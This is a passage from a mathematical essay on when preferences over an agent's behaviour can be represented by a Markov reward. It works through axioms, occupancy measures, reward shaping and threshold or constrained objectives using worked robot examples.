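With a fixed discount γ, staying for one step before starting a plan would multiply the gap between that plan and staying forever by γ. The gap shrinks from 20 to 10 on the high path, which requires γ to be ½, but from 80 to 70 on the middle path, which requires ⅞. The conflict disappears if Γ is ½ for staying high and ⅞ for staying in the middle.

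An agent that finds the optimal policy does not need a variable discount. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward reproduces the utility of the optimal policy from every state and of every first action followed by optimal behaviour. But that reward can rank other policies wrongly. In one completion of the example, dropping from the high path to the middle and staying there has utility −2, while staying high has utility 50. The reward for γ = 0.9 values the first plan at −20 and the second at −30, which reverses their order.

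Γ can even exceed 1. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and then heads down. Let each attempt have reward 25 and Γ = 1.2. The utility U of always trying to stay must satisfy

U = 25 + 1.2·(½U + ½·80),

so U = 182.5. The discounted rewards would grow without limit if the agent never slipped, but the probability of that is zero.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) adapts these axioms to agents that randomise deliberately. Many learning algorithms choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. They also add a bonus to a policy's value for its entropy, a measure of randomness. With β = 1 and two actions worth 1 each, the bonus raises the value of the choice to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, whereas under independence an even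 toss between the actions would be worth 1. Pitis therefore applies independence only to external lotteries over deterministic plans, and uses separate axioms for the agent's own choices. On this account, being able to choose is worth more than being given the same distribution of outcomes, so a ranking of trajectory lotteries cannot capture the preference.

The new axioms for choices single out the e^(βQ) rule and the entropy bonus. One of them ties an action's probability to the value lost by removing it. As Pitis acknowledges, this is a strong assumption, and much of the result depends on it. The derivation of R and Γ also has a small gap, because it needs dynamic consistency for lotteries over deterministic plans, while the paper states it only for single plans. The coin collector example illustrates the difference, since agreement about single trajectories was not enough there.

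### Temporal γ-indifference

For Bowling and colleagues, a transition t is one observation and one action. They assign each transition a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for all lotteries A and B over histories and every transition t,

w·(t·A) + (1−w)·B ~ w·(t·B) + (1−w)·A, where w = 1/(1+γ(t)).

The formula compares strengths of preference without referring to utility. If A is better than B, the preference for t·A over t·B is γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B. When γ(t) = 1, both weights are ½, so if two histories are equally likely and t must come before one of them, it makes no difference which one t precedes.

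To derive the reward, choose the VNM utility that gives the empty history ε the value 0, and write γ for γ(t). Let A be a single history h and B the empty history. Since t·ε is just t, the axiom becomes

w·(t·h) + (1−w)·ε ~ w·t + (1−w)·h.

Equally good lotteries have equal expected utility, so

w·u(t·h) + (1−w)·u(ε) = w·u(t) + (1−w)·u(h).

Since (1−w)/w = γ, dividing by w gives

u(t·h) + γ·u(ε) = u(t) + γ·u(h).

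Finally, u(ε) = 0, and we can define r(t) as u(t), which leaves

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

Conversely, if a utility has this form, then u(t·h) − γ(t)·u(h) is the same for every h, and reversing the steps gives the axiom. So the five axioms hold exactly when a Markov reward and a transition-dependent discount represent the preferences.

Applying the equation repeatedly to a history t₁t₂t₃ gives the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). The expected utility of a policy's first n steps is therefore its expected discounted reward over those steps, so the rule that compares policies at all sufficiently large lengths gives the same ranking whether we apply it to the preferences or to the rewards.

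### Recovering the numbers

Suppose a robot in a single room can mop (m) or sweep (s), and its owner's preferences satisfy the five axioms. Of the histories ε (doing nothing), m, s, mm and ss, the owner considers mm the best and ε the worst. Mopping once and sweeping twice are each as good as a ⅔ chance of mm and a ⅓ chance of ε. Sweeping once is as good as a ⅓ chance of mm and a ⅔ chance of ε.

Setting u(mm) = 6 gives u(m) = 4, u(ss) = 4 and u(s) = 2. The rewards are therefore r(m) = 4 and r(s) = 2. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), we can find each discount from

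γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1,

which gives γ(m) = 6/4 − 1 = ½ and γ(s) = 4/2 − 1 = 1.

These four numbers determine the utility of every other history. Mopping and then sweeping has utility 4 + ½·2 = 5, while sweeping and then mopping has utility 2 + 4 = 6. We can check the axiom with t = m, A = s and B = ε, which gives weights of ⅔ and ⅓. The left side has expected utility ⅔·5 = 10/3, and the right side has ⅔·4 + ⅓·2 = 10/3.

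Bowling and colleagues give this construction as an algorithm. It sorts the empty history, the single transitions and the doubled transitions, then finds the break-even weights by repeated search. The number of histories it sorts grows only linearly with the number of transitions.

The formula for γ(t) divides by zero when u(t) = 0, which is a practical problem because almost every transition in many tasks has zero reward. We can avoid this by choosing any history h with nonzero utility and using γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)]/u(h) instead. The algorithm also assumes that the axioms hold. It takes no input on how the owner values mopping followed by sweeping, so it would return numbers even if the owner's real preference depended on combining the two jobs.

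### How the axioms relate to one another

Under the VNM axioms, temporal γ-indifference amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

If γ(t) is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so memorylessness holds. Conversely, memorylessness gives an affine utility whose multiplier can serve as γ(t). Bowling and colleagues therefore prove that the two axioms are equivalent if γ(t) is allowed to exceed 1. They state the result for every γ(t) ≥ 0, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence fails at zero. A transition with γ(t) = 0 makes all futures equally good, as at the end of an episode, whereas memorylessness would preserve any preference between them.

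Their second theorem is that, given the four VNM axioms, additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1 for every transition. The new axiom therefore covers both plain and discounted sums, and it allows episodes to end. Because γ cannot exceed 1, it excludes the training course that triples the value of what follows, a case that memorylessness and Pitis's axioms both allow.

The systems also differ in what they take as outcomes:

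| | Outcomes | What the discount depends on | Range of the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | A state together with a policy | State and action | Positive, with eventual shrinking |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, memorylessness | Finite trajectories the environment allows | State, action and next state | Positive |
| Bowling and colleagues | All finite histories | Observation and action | 0 to 1 |

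All three require preferences over lotteries that may be impossible for any policy to produce. Bowling and colleagues require the most, because they want a goal to be independent of any environment and so let any transition follow any other. To use their algorithm for the two-room robot, the owner would have to evaluate mopping the kitchen twice in a row, though the robot always visits the hall in between.

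Temporal γ-indifference also compares histories of different lengths. Someone who judges such histories may think about what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* finds that if such people's judgements align with their preferences over infinite trajectory lotteries, they rank partial trajectories by the reward so far plus the value expected from the final state. Their rankings then reflect their beliefs about the agent's future behaviour as well as their goals. To obtain the utilities that Bowling and colleagues need, the owner must judge each history as if nothing followed it.

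### What a single discount factor requires

Most RL algorithms use one constant discount factor γ, which none of these axiom systems guarantees. The simplest solution is to put the constant into the axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* does this for vector-valued rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does it for preferences over distributions of returns, with an axiom called Fixed Discount Indifference.

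We can also state the requirement without naming a number. Suppose the five axioms hold and the person is not indifferent between all histories. The discount is then constant exactly when, for all transitions t and t′ and all lotteries A and B,

½(t·A) + ½(t′·B) ~ ½(t·B) + ½(t′·A).

In terms of utility, this condition means that γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)] = γ(t′)·[u(A) − u(B)]. If A and B differ in utility, then γ(t) = γ(t′). The mopping robot violates the condition. With t = m, t′ = s, A = s and B = ε, the condition's left side has expected utility ½·5 + ½·2 = 3.5 and its right side has ½·4 + ½·4 = 4.

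Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh discuss a similar condition in which whole trajectories replace t and t′. Because trajectories can differ in length, that condition forces the multiplier to be 1. Restricting the condition to single transitions allows the multiplier to be any constant.

To get γ below 1, we also need a form of impatience. Suppose A is better than B and each has an even chance of happening. If t must come before one of them, the person must strictly prefer that it delay B rather than A.

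Rationality does not seem to require a constant discount. If one action takes an hour and another takes two, a person who discounts by 0.9 per hour should discount by 0.9 after the first and 0.81 after the second. A constant discount per transition would ignore this difference. Bowling and colleagues also note that a constant discount cannot describe episodic problems in which the discount stays positive until the end and then becomes zero.

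### Whether the past should matter

Memorylessness looks most convincing when we consider people who change their minds. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Adding a 100-day wait before the second choice turns it into the first and reverses the ranking, which violates memorylessness. If the person judges the choice afresh on day 100, they will abandon their plan to wait for the $110.

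But memorylessness is not needed to prevent this. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues define sequential consistency, which requires that two continuations of a history be ranked the same way whether that history is certain or only one of several possibilities. They point out that independence already implies it. A person who assigns utilities to whole histories at the start and keeps to them will carry out their plans even if those utilities violate memorylessness.

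The owner who wants a different job done in each room is such a person. If the robot has mopped the kitchen, the owner prefers sweeping the hall to mopping it. By temporal γ-indifference, the owner must then also prefer sweeping the hall when it is considered on its own. If the robot has swept the kitchen, the owner prefers mopping the hall, so they must prefer mopping when it is considered on its own. These two conclusions contradict each other, so no γ satisfies the axiom. However, the owner never has a reason to revise a plan and only has to remember which job the robot did in the kitchen.

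Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's argument from prediction does not show that the owner is making a mistake. The current room is enough to predict where the robot will go next, but judging what the robot should do there may require different information.

One can keep the axiom by changing the state. Pitis gives a general construction that groups histories if they end in the same environment state and lead to the same ranking of all continuations. For the owner who scores each round of kitchen and hall separately, this splits the hall into two states, as before, and leaves the kitchen as one. Bowling and colleagues allow something similar when a designer supplies the reward, since the designer may observe more than the agent does.

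This solution also weakens the axiom. If the state records the whole past, only one history leads to each state from a given start. The same choice then never arises after two different pasts, so memorylessness does not restrict how the person ranks complete histories from that start. I would therefore treat memorylessness as a condition on the description of the environment as much as on the person. It does restrict preferences when the designer has to work with a fixed, small set of states, as is usual in RL.

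*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) offers an alternative in which preferences depend on a record that changes after each choice and new state. Its dynamic consistency axiom requires that if one plan is at least as good as another in every possible next state, given the updated record, then it is also at least as good now. The past can therefore affect how someone judges the future without making their judgements inconsistent from one step to the next.

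### The claim to have settled the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions about goals, policies and cumulative reward, the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if preferences satisfy the five axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues accept this as a full characterisation, and argue that designers should ask whether it is appropriate to force every goal to satisfy the axioms.

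The conclusion depends on how preferences over histories determine preferences over policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the rule of eventual preference as a natural choice, but only one of several. This qualification is notable because David Abel also co-wrote the original paper. Abel and Ho suspect that existing work covers only a small fraction of the possible ways to connect rewards with preferences.

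Even with the eventual rule, the "only if" half of the conclusion does not hold for policies. Suppose someone ranks lotteries over histories by expected average reward per step, where pressing a button earns 1 and waiting earns 0. One press averages 1, while nine presses and a wait average 0.9. Adding a wait to the start of each history changes the averages to ½ and 9/11, which reverses the ranking. These preferences satisfy the four VNM axioms but violate temporal γ-indifference for every γ.

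Yet the resulting ranking of policies has a Markov reward in every environment. The eventual rule compares two policies only at equal lengths. At length n, the average reward is the total divided by n, so ranking policies by average reward gives the same order as ranking them by total reward. The violation of the axiom comes from comparing histories of different lengths, which the rule never does.

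The theorem about lotteries over histories remains correct, and its "if" half still applies to policies, so preferences that satisfy the five axioms yield a reward function. But a policy ordering can have a reward function even when the preferences violate the fifth axiom. A single environment allows more such cases, because the violation may involve histories that cannot occur there.

A ranking of policies contains no preferences between a history and a longer version of it, so a designer who has only such a ranking cannot check temporal γ-indifference without inventing additional preferences. Skalse and Abate instead look for necessary and sufficient conditions that apply directly to policy orderings.

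## Axioms on how often a policy visits each transition

To state conditions directly on a ranking of policies, we need a feature of each policy that determines its value under every Markov reward. How often the policy makes each transition does this. There are finitely many transitions, so we also have a finite set of outcomes again, as in the VNM theorem.

### Visits as a lottery

The occupancy measure η of a policy assigns to each transition the number

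η(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ·P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′),

where t runs over all steps from 0. This is the expected number of times the policy makes the transition, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. Expected return adds up discounted rewards step by step. If we add up the same terms transition by transition, we get

J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′)·R(s, a, s′) = η·R.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this as splitting J into two steps. The step from π to η does not involve the reward, and the step from η to J is linear.

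With γ = ½, the cleaning robot's mop–sweep policy has a discounted count of 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 for mopping the kitchen and ½ + ⅛ + … = 2/3 for sweeping the hall. If each mop and each sweep earns a reward of 3, the policy's value is 4 + 2 = 6, as before.

The entries of η sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so (1−γ)η is a probability distribution over transitions. We can sample from it by picking step t of a run with probability (1−γ)γᵗ and recording the transition that the agent makes at that step. For mop–sweep, the sampled transition is mopping the kitchen with probability 2/3 and sweeping the hall with probability 1/3. The expected reward of the sampled transition is (1−γ)J for any policy, so a Markov reward is a VNM utility function for someone who cares only about that transition.

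### The shape of the achievable visits

An agent cannot produce every distribution over transitions. A robot that starts in the kitchen, for example, cannot make all its visits to the hall. Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and μ(s) the probability that it starts there. For every state s′,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ·Σ x(s, a)·τ(s′ | s, a),

where the last sum runs over all states s and actions a. The left side counts visits to s′. The right side counts the ways of getting there: the agent either starts in s′ or arrives from the previous step, and a later visit counts less by a factor of γ. The full occupancy measure follows from x, because η(s, a, s′) = x(s, a)·τ(s′ | s, a).

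These equations, together with the requirement that no x(s, a) is negative, are the only constraints. Given any x that satisfies them, we can define a stationary policy by

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b),

with any choice of action in states where the denominator is zero. Under a fixed stationary policy, the equations have only one solution. If there were two, their difference would have to equal γ times what the transitions turn it into. Transitions cannot increase the total size of a difference, so it would be no larger than γ times itself, and hence zero. The visits of π are therefore exactly x. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes this correspondence from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes.

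Finitely many linear constraints on a bounded set define a convex polytope, H. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) traces this result to Derman in 1970. Every corner of H belongs to a deterministic stationary policy. If a policy randomises in a state it visits, its η lies strictly between those of policies that always make one choice there, so it is not a corner. In the earlier case of 20 states and three actions, H can have a corner for each of the 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but 20 equations and 60 inequalities are enough to describe it.

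The robot's H is a rectangle. Its coordinates are the discounted numbers of times the robot mops the kitchen, from 0 to 4/3, and the hall, from 0 to 2/3. The corners correspond to the robot's four deterministic policies.

The visits of history-dependent policies satisfy the same equations, so every history-dependent policy has the same η as some stationary one. Suppose the robot mops the kitchen on its first visit, sweeps it on its second, and keeps alternating. It mops there 1 + 1/16 + … = 16/15 times and sweeps ¼ + 1/64 + … = 4/15 times. A robot that ignores the past and mops the kitchen with probability ⅘ on every visit has the same two totals.

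### Staying, leaving and a probability of 10/11

Because H is convex, any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, and a stationary policy achieves it. To find that policy, let d₁(s) and d₂(s) be the total discounted visits to state s under π₁ and π₂. The mixture with weights w and 1−w belongs to

π(a | s) = [w·d₁(s)·π₁(a | s) + (1−w)·d₂(s)·π₂(a | s)] / [w·d₁(s) + (1−w)·d₂(s)].

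The formula resembles the one that let an agent with memory imitate a coin toss, but its weights come from visits to the current state rather than from the probability of the history so far. An action counts for more if its policy spends more time in that state.

Suppose an agent starts in a room and at each step either stays or leaves. Once outside, it remains there. Let γ = 0.9. "Stay forever" makes 10 discounted stays and never leaves. "Leave at once" makes no stays, one departure and 9 steps outside. An even mixture of their visits has 5 stays, half a departure and 4.5 steps outside. In the room, the agent must therefore stay with probability

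5 / (5 + ½) = 10/11.

We can check this by following the policy. Each step in the room leads to another with probability 10/11, so the expected discounted number of steps there is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 10/11) = 5.5. Of these, 5 are stays and 0.5 are departures. Averaging the action probabilities would instead give a policy that stays with probability ½ and makes only about 0.9 discounted stays.

The 10/11 policy has the same visits as a fair coin toss between staying forever and leaving at once, but a different trajectory lottery. After the coin toss, the agent stays in the room forever with probability ½. Under the 10/11 policy, it is certain to leave eventually, after ten stays on average. With probability 10/121, or about 8%, it stays exactly once and then leaves, which never happens after the coin toss. Every Markov reward with γ = 0.9 still gives the coin toss and the 10/11 policy the same value.

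For a discount factor γ, the same calculation gives a probability of 1/(2−γ), which is ⅔ when γ = ½ and 100/101 when γ = 0.99.

### The theorem for visit frequencies

Fix an environment and a discount factor γ. A policy ordering comes from a Markov reward with that γ exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Policies with equal η tie.
- The resulting ordering of H satisfies the VNM axioms, where a mixture means a weighted average of occupancy measures.

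This holds whether the ordering is over stationary or history-dependent policies. A policy ordering is already complete and transitive, so the second condition adds only independence and continuity.

One direction, that preferences represented by a reward function R satisfy the axioms, follows from J = η·R. Policies with equal η have equal values, and the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Independence and continuity then hold as they do for expected utility.

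For the other direction, H is a mixture space, so by Herstein and Milnor's theorem some function U represents the ordering and assigns each mixture the weighted average of its parts' values. As with fixed-length episodes, U(η) is then η·R plus a constant c. The entries of η sum to 1/(1−γ), so adding (1−γ)c to every entry of R absorbs the constant. With this adjusted R, U(η) = η·R, and the entries of R are the required rewards.

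We could also use the original proof for finitely many outcomes, treating the deterministic stationary policies as the outcomes. Every occupancy measure is a mixture of the occupancy measures of these policies, so one of these policies is best and one is worst, and the substitutions end after finitely many steps.

The four axioms alone yield a reward on histories. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* states the VNM theorem in this form for finite episodes. A reward on single transitions also requires indifference between policies with equal η.

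The environment has to be fixed because the polytope depends on both the transition probabilities and the starting distribution (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). The discount factor γ also matters, and a designer who can choose it freely needs the conditions to hold for at least one value of γ.

Sometimes only one value of γ fits a person's preferences. Suppose the agent can stay in the room, leave for the garden or leave for the cellar. The person strictly prefers the garden to the cellar, and considers staying forever as good as leaving at once with an even chance of either. If the garden is worth 1 and the cellar 0, staying forever is worth ½. An even mixture of staying forever and going to the garden is therefore worth ¾, as is leaving at once with a 75% chance of the garden and a 25% chance of the cellar. If the person is indifferent between this last option and a policy that,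 at each step, stays with probability 10/11 and otherwise goes to the garden, then γ must be 0.9. With γ = ½, that policy would be worth only 7/12.

### How much the conditions demand

The tie condition is mild for stationary policies. Subramani and colleagues prove that two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure η if and only if they have the same trajectory lottery. The measure determines a stationary policy's action probabilities in every state it visits, and the policy's action probabilities in other states never affect the trajectory. Anyone who ranks stationary policies by their trajectory lotteries alone therefore satisfies the tie condition.

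Independence over visits is the axiom that needs justifying. The usual defence of independence relies on a coin toss between B and C. If A is better than B, replacing B with A improves the outcome if the coin selects that side and changes nothing if it selects C. The 10/11 policy contains no such toss, and the agent never turns out to be following either "stay forever" or "leave at once". Someone who wants the agent to leave eventually, and doesn't mind when, can reasonably rank the 10/11 policy level with leaving at once, although independence over visits would place it strictly between leaving at once and staying forever.

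The defence works for snapshots because a snapshot shows only one transition, whichever policy produced the run, and a lottery over snapshots is an ordinary lottery. But relying on snapshots assumes that the person doesn't care how the transitions of a run fit together, which is the point in dispute.

Independence over visits has one practical advantage over ordinary independence, because a ranking of stationary policies can violate it. The earlier two-peak ranking, which favoured taking action a with probability p = ¼ or p = ¾, satisfied ordinary independence because no proper mixture of different stationary policies was itself stationary. In an endless, discounted version of the task, the discounted visits are p/(1−γ) for a and (1−p)/(1−γ) for the other action, so averaging the visits for p = ¼ and p = ¾ gives the visits for p = ½. Since the first two policies tie for best, independence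 over visits requires p = ½ to tie with them, but the ranking puts it lower.

If policies may depend on history, an agent with memory can toss a coin to choose between two policies, and the occupancy measure η of the toss is the mixture of theirs. If a ranking satisfies independence and continuity over trajectory lotteries and treats policies with equal η as tied, it also satisfies both axioms over visits, because we can replace every mixture of visits with a coin toss that has the same η. So a ranking of history-dependent policies comes from a Markov reward with the given γ exactly when it obeys the ordinary VNM axioms and policies with equal η tie.

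This version does not need the extra axioms for infinite trajectories. Its tie condition rules out the ranking by D, the probability not concentrated on single trajectories, which obeys all four VNM axioms but has no trajectory utility. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has D = 1, while one that tosses once and repeats the resulting action forever has D = 0, although both take each action equally often in expectation.

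The tie condition is now all that a Markov reward requires beyond the VNM axioms, and it is hard to accept as a requirement of rationality. It requires indifference between alternating jobs in the kitchen and choosing the job at random with probability ⅘ of mopping, and between the 10/11 policy and a toss that may leave the agent in the room forever. Subramani and colleagues note that a reward machine can distinguish history-dependent policies with equal η, so the condition excludes some objectives that RL researchers already use.

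*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) confirms that η also determines expected return for policies with memory. The paper requires these policies to reset their memory at the start of every trajectory, because otherwise their occupancy measures may not be well defined.

Unlike temporal γ-indifference, the tie condition refers only to policies, but it is not much easier to judge. A designer asked to compare the coin toss with the 10/11 policy may have no view, and the probability in the question changes with γ.

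### The different-actions task as a crossing of diagonals

The preferences of an owner who wants a different job done in each room conflict with independence over visits. Under the round-by-round scoring used earlier, mop–sweep and sweep–mop are worth 4/3 and the other two deterministic policies, mop–mop and sweep–sweep, are worth 0. Each pair forms opposite corners of the rectangle H, so the diagonals cross at the centre, which represents the policy of tossing a fair coin in each room.

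That policy is an even mixture, by visits, of the two best policies and also of the two worst, so independence requires it to be both as good as the best and as bad as the worst. The owner values it at 2/3. There is no such conflict over trajectory lotteries, because a coin toss between the two best policies is worth 4/3.

The same picture explains why the task remains inexpressible when actions affect movement. Suppose the agent starts in the left or right state with equal probability, action 1 keeps it where it is, action 2 moves it to the other state, and γ = ½. The four deterministic policies have these discounted visits:

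| Policy | Left, action 1 | Left, action 2 | Right, action 1 | Right, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 3/2 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 21 | 0 | ½ | 3/2 | 0 |

An even mixture of 12 and 21 has visits of ¾, ¼, ¾ and ¼, and so does a mixture with weight ¾ on 11 and ¼ on 22. The diagonals still cross, though no longer in the middle, so a ranking that places both 12 and 21 above both 11 and 22 violates independence here.

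This happens under all transition probabilities. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* shows that if every policy visits every state, the polytope has the same arrangement of corners and edges as the set of stationary policies. With two states and two actions, both are convex quadrilaterals in which 12 is opposite 21 and 11 is opposite 22, so the diagonals cross. If some policy never visits one of the states, changing its action there leaves η the same but makes an acceptable policy unacceptable or the reverse, so the task violates the tie condition instead.

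### How far the ranking determines the reward

The VNM theorem determines utility up to its zero and unit. In the same way, a policy ordering determines J up to its zero and unit, but many different rewards produce the same J. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the agent can reach every state, two rewards give the same policy ordering if and only if we can turn one into the other by some combination of three operations:

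- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping chooses a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′.
- Redistribution over next states changes the rewards R(s, a, s′) in any way that preserves the expected reward for taking a in s.

Potential shaping doesn't change how policies are ranked, because its terms cancel along a trajectory. It adds γ·Φ(s′) to the reward when the agent enters a state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) one step later, when rewards are discounted by another factor of γ. In an infinite trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains. All policies share the same starting distribution, so shaping changes all their values by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same for all states.

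The effect on individual rewards can be surprising. The robot's original reward was 3 for mopping the kitchen, 3 for sweeping the hall and nothing otherwise. Setting Φ to 0 for the kitchen and 2 for the hall gives new rewards:

| | Mop | Sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 4 | 1 |
| Hall | −2 | 1 |

The values of the four policies are still 6, 4, 2 and 0. Sweeping the kitchen now appears worthwhile and mopping the hall appears harmful, but the owner's preferences have not changed. The size or sign of a single reward therefore doesn't show how much the owner values that transition.

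To prove that no other operations are needed, Skalse and Abate count dimensions. With four states and three actions, there are 48 rewards, one for each transition. The polytope H has |S|·(|A|−1) = 8 dimensions, so J depends on 8 + 1 = 9 independent combinations of the rewards, and the remaining 39 dimensions don't affect J. Redistribution accounts for 36 of these, and potential shaping that leaves J unchanged accounts for the other 3, with no overlap. Of the nine combinations, one only shifts all the values of J together and another only sets their scale, so seven numbers determine the ordering unless all policies tie.

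Two rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. In the earlier example of an action that leads to x or y with equal probability, rewards of 1 for each are equivalent to 10 for x and −8 for y. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to x, the action earns 1 under the first reward and 10 under the second. Skalse and Abate study this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. They find that even slightly wrong assumptions about the discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

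Nobody has yet determined which reward functions rank policies the same way in every environment. In 2025, Skalse pointed out that scaling and potential shaping do not cover all cases. Suppose a reward function is nonzero only for taking action a in one particular state, giving 1 for arriving in s₁ and some small positive ε for arriving in s₂. Swapping the two values never changes the ranking, because both reward functions rank policies by how often they take a in that state, or rank all policies equally if a never leads to s₁ or s₂.

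### Exact conditions for other ways of specifying objectives

Skalse also called for necessary and sufficient conditions for an objective to be expressible in each specification language. The two conditions above do this for Markov rewards in a fixed environment with a fixed γ. They also apply to reward machines if the machine's states and transitions are given and only the rewards are free. Then η must count transitions of the environment and the machine together, and the ordering must cover history-dependent policies.

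The tie condition alone permits a much broader class of objectives. Subramani and colleagues consider objectives that use several Markov rewards and rank policies by their lists of expected returns, in any complete and transitive way. They prove that, for stationary policies, these objectives express exactly the rankings that depend only on η, provided the designer may use as many as |S|·|A|·|S| reward functions. For stationary policies, adding independence and continuity over visits therefore narrows these rankings to those that a single Markov reward can express.

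These conditions are exact, but they may disappoint a designer because they come close to restating that J is linear in η. A designer with a list of particular comparisons would still use Abel and colleagues' linear program to test them. The conditions are useful for finding out why an ordering has no Markov reward for a given γ. Either it does not tie some policies with equal visits, or it violates independence or continuity over visits.

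*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) keeps the occupancy measures but does not require preferences to rank the policies. It uses a margin M(z, z′), which measures how strongly someone prefers one state–action pair z to another pair z′. Swapping the pairs changes the sign. The comparison between two policies is the expected margin when one pair is drawn at random from each policy's visits. Policies that visit every pair equally often are therefore always interchangeable, as the tie condition requires.

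If M(z, z′) = r(z) − r(z′) for some reward r, the comparison reduces to a difference in expected reward. Such an r exists exactly when margins add up, so that M(z, z″) = M(z, z′) + M(z′, z″) for all z, z′ and z″. Margins that form a cycle violate this condition. For instance, somebody may judge a robot by its position, speed and stability, and prefer whichever option is better on two of the three. They can then prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A.

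Such a cycle violates independence as well as transitivity. If each win in the cycle has a margin of 1, a toss between A and C loses to a toss between B and C by an average of ¼. The four possible pairings have margins of 1 for A against B, −1 for A against C, −1 for C against B and 0 for C against C. Replacing B with A therefore makes the toss worse, even though A beats B.

Colaço Carr and colleagues measure visits by their long-run average frequency and leave the discounted version to Colaço Carr's master's thesis. Their results, which include the existence of a stationary policy that no other policy beats, require the environment to be unichain, meaning that under each deterministic stationary policy, the agent eventually settles into the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. The achievable frequencies then form a convex polytope, and for each point in it, some stationary policy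 produces those frequencies, as with discounting.

The example of the room that the agent can leave shows why the unichain assumption is needed. Under "stay forever", an agent in the room remains there and one outside remains outside, so the environment is not unichain. In the long run, an agent that starts in the room and follows a stationary policy spends all its time there if it never leaves, and none of it otherwise. No stationary policy gives the even long-run split that a coin toss between staying and leaving produces, although the 10/11 policy does match the coin toss when visits are discounted with γ = 0.9.

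The margins are an input to this framework, whereas Skalse starts from the objective and asks whether a language can express it. The condition that margins add up identifies which margins come from a reward. It does not by itself identify which rankings of policies come from a reward, because different margins can rank two policies the same way.

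## Objectives that break an axiom, and whether the axiom or the objective is at fault

Designers ask for things like a 95% success rate, speed within a safety limit, or steady returns, and rarely think in terms of occupancy measures. Whether such an objective obeys the VNM axioms often depends on whether a nonlinear function is applied before or after taking the expectation. Applying it to each trajectory's return first gives a trajectory utility, which obeys independence, whereas applying it to the expected return usually violates independence.

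### A required probability of success

Subramani and colleagues give a simple case in which an agent chooses once between action a, which succeeds, and action b, which fails. The objective scores a policy 1 if it succeeds with probability at least ½, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a and tossing a fair coin both score 1, while always choosing b scores 0.

No trajectory utility gives this ranking, because the expected utility of the coin toss lies halfway between the utilities of the two actions. The ranking violates independence. Since a is better than b, independence requires an even mixture of a with a, which is just a, to be better than an even mixture of b with a, which is the fair coin. The objective ranks them equal. With only one decision to make, any mixture of two policies is itself a stationary policy, so the agent can carry out every lottery in this argument.

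Continuity holds in the form used so far. The ranking has only two levels, so the middle one of any three lotteries ties with the best or the worst, and a weight of 1 or 0 satisfies the axiom. Herstein and Milnor's version fails, however, because a mixture is no better than b exactly when its weight on a is strictly below ½, and the set of such weights isn't closed.

People who state a threshold objective often don't mean it literally. Suppose a contract requires a supplier to deliver at least 95 of every 100 parcels on time. If each parcel independently has a 95% chance of being on time, the supplier meets the target with probability 62%. If each has a 98% chance, the probability is 98%. A threshold of 0.95 on the per-parcel probability would rank these two suppliers equal, but the customer should prefer the second. If we instead treat the whole batch as the outcome, with utility 1 when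 at least 95 parcels are on time and 0 otherwise, the objective obeys all four axioms, so the fault here is in the first description of the goal.

In Subramani and colleagues' second example, two actions earn the same reward, and the objective penalises randomness by subtracting a multiple of the policy's entropy. The two deterministic policies tie, and every random policy ranks below them, whereas independence would make all of them equally good. The entropy bonus described earlier also breaks the axiom, but in this choice it would rank random policies above deterministic ones.

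### A limit on a second reward

In a constrained problem, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some limit. Bowling and colleagues use an agent that chooses L or R twice and receives these totals:

| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The expected second reward must be at least 0. Any lottery that meets this constraint ranks above any that does not, and lotteries that meet it rank by the first reward.

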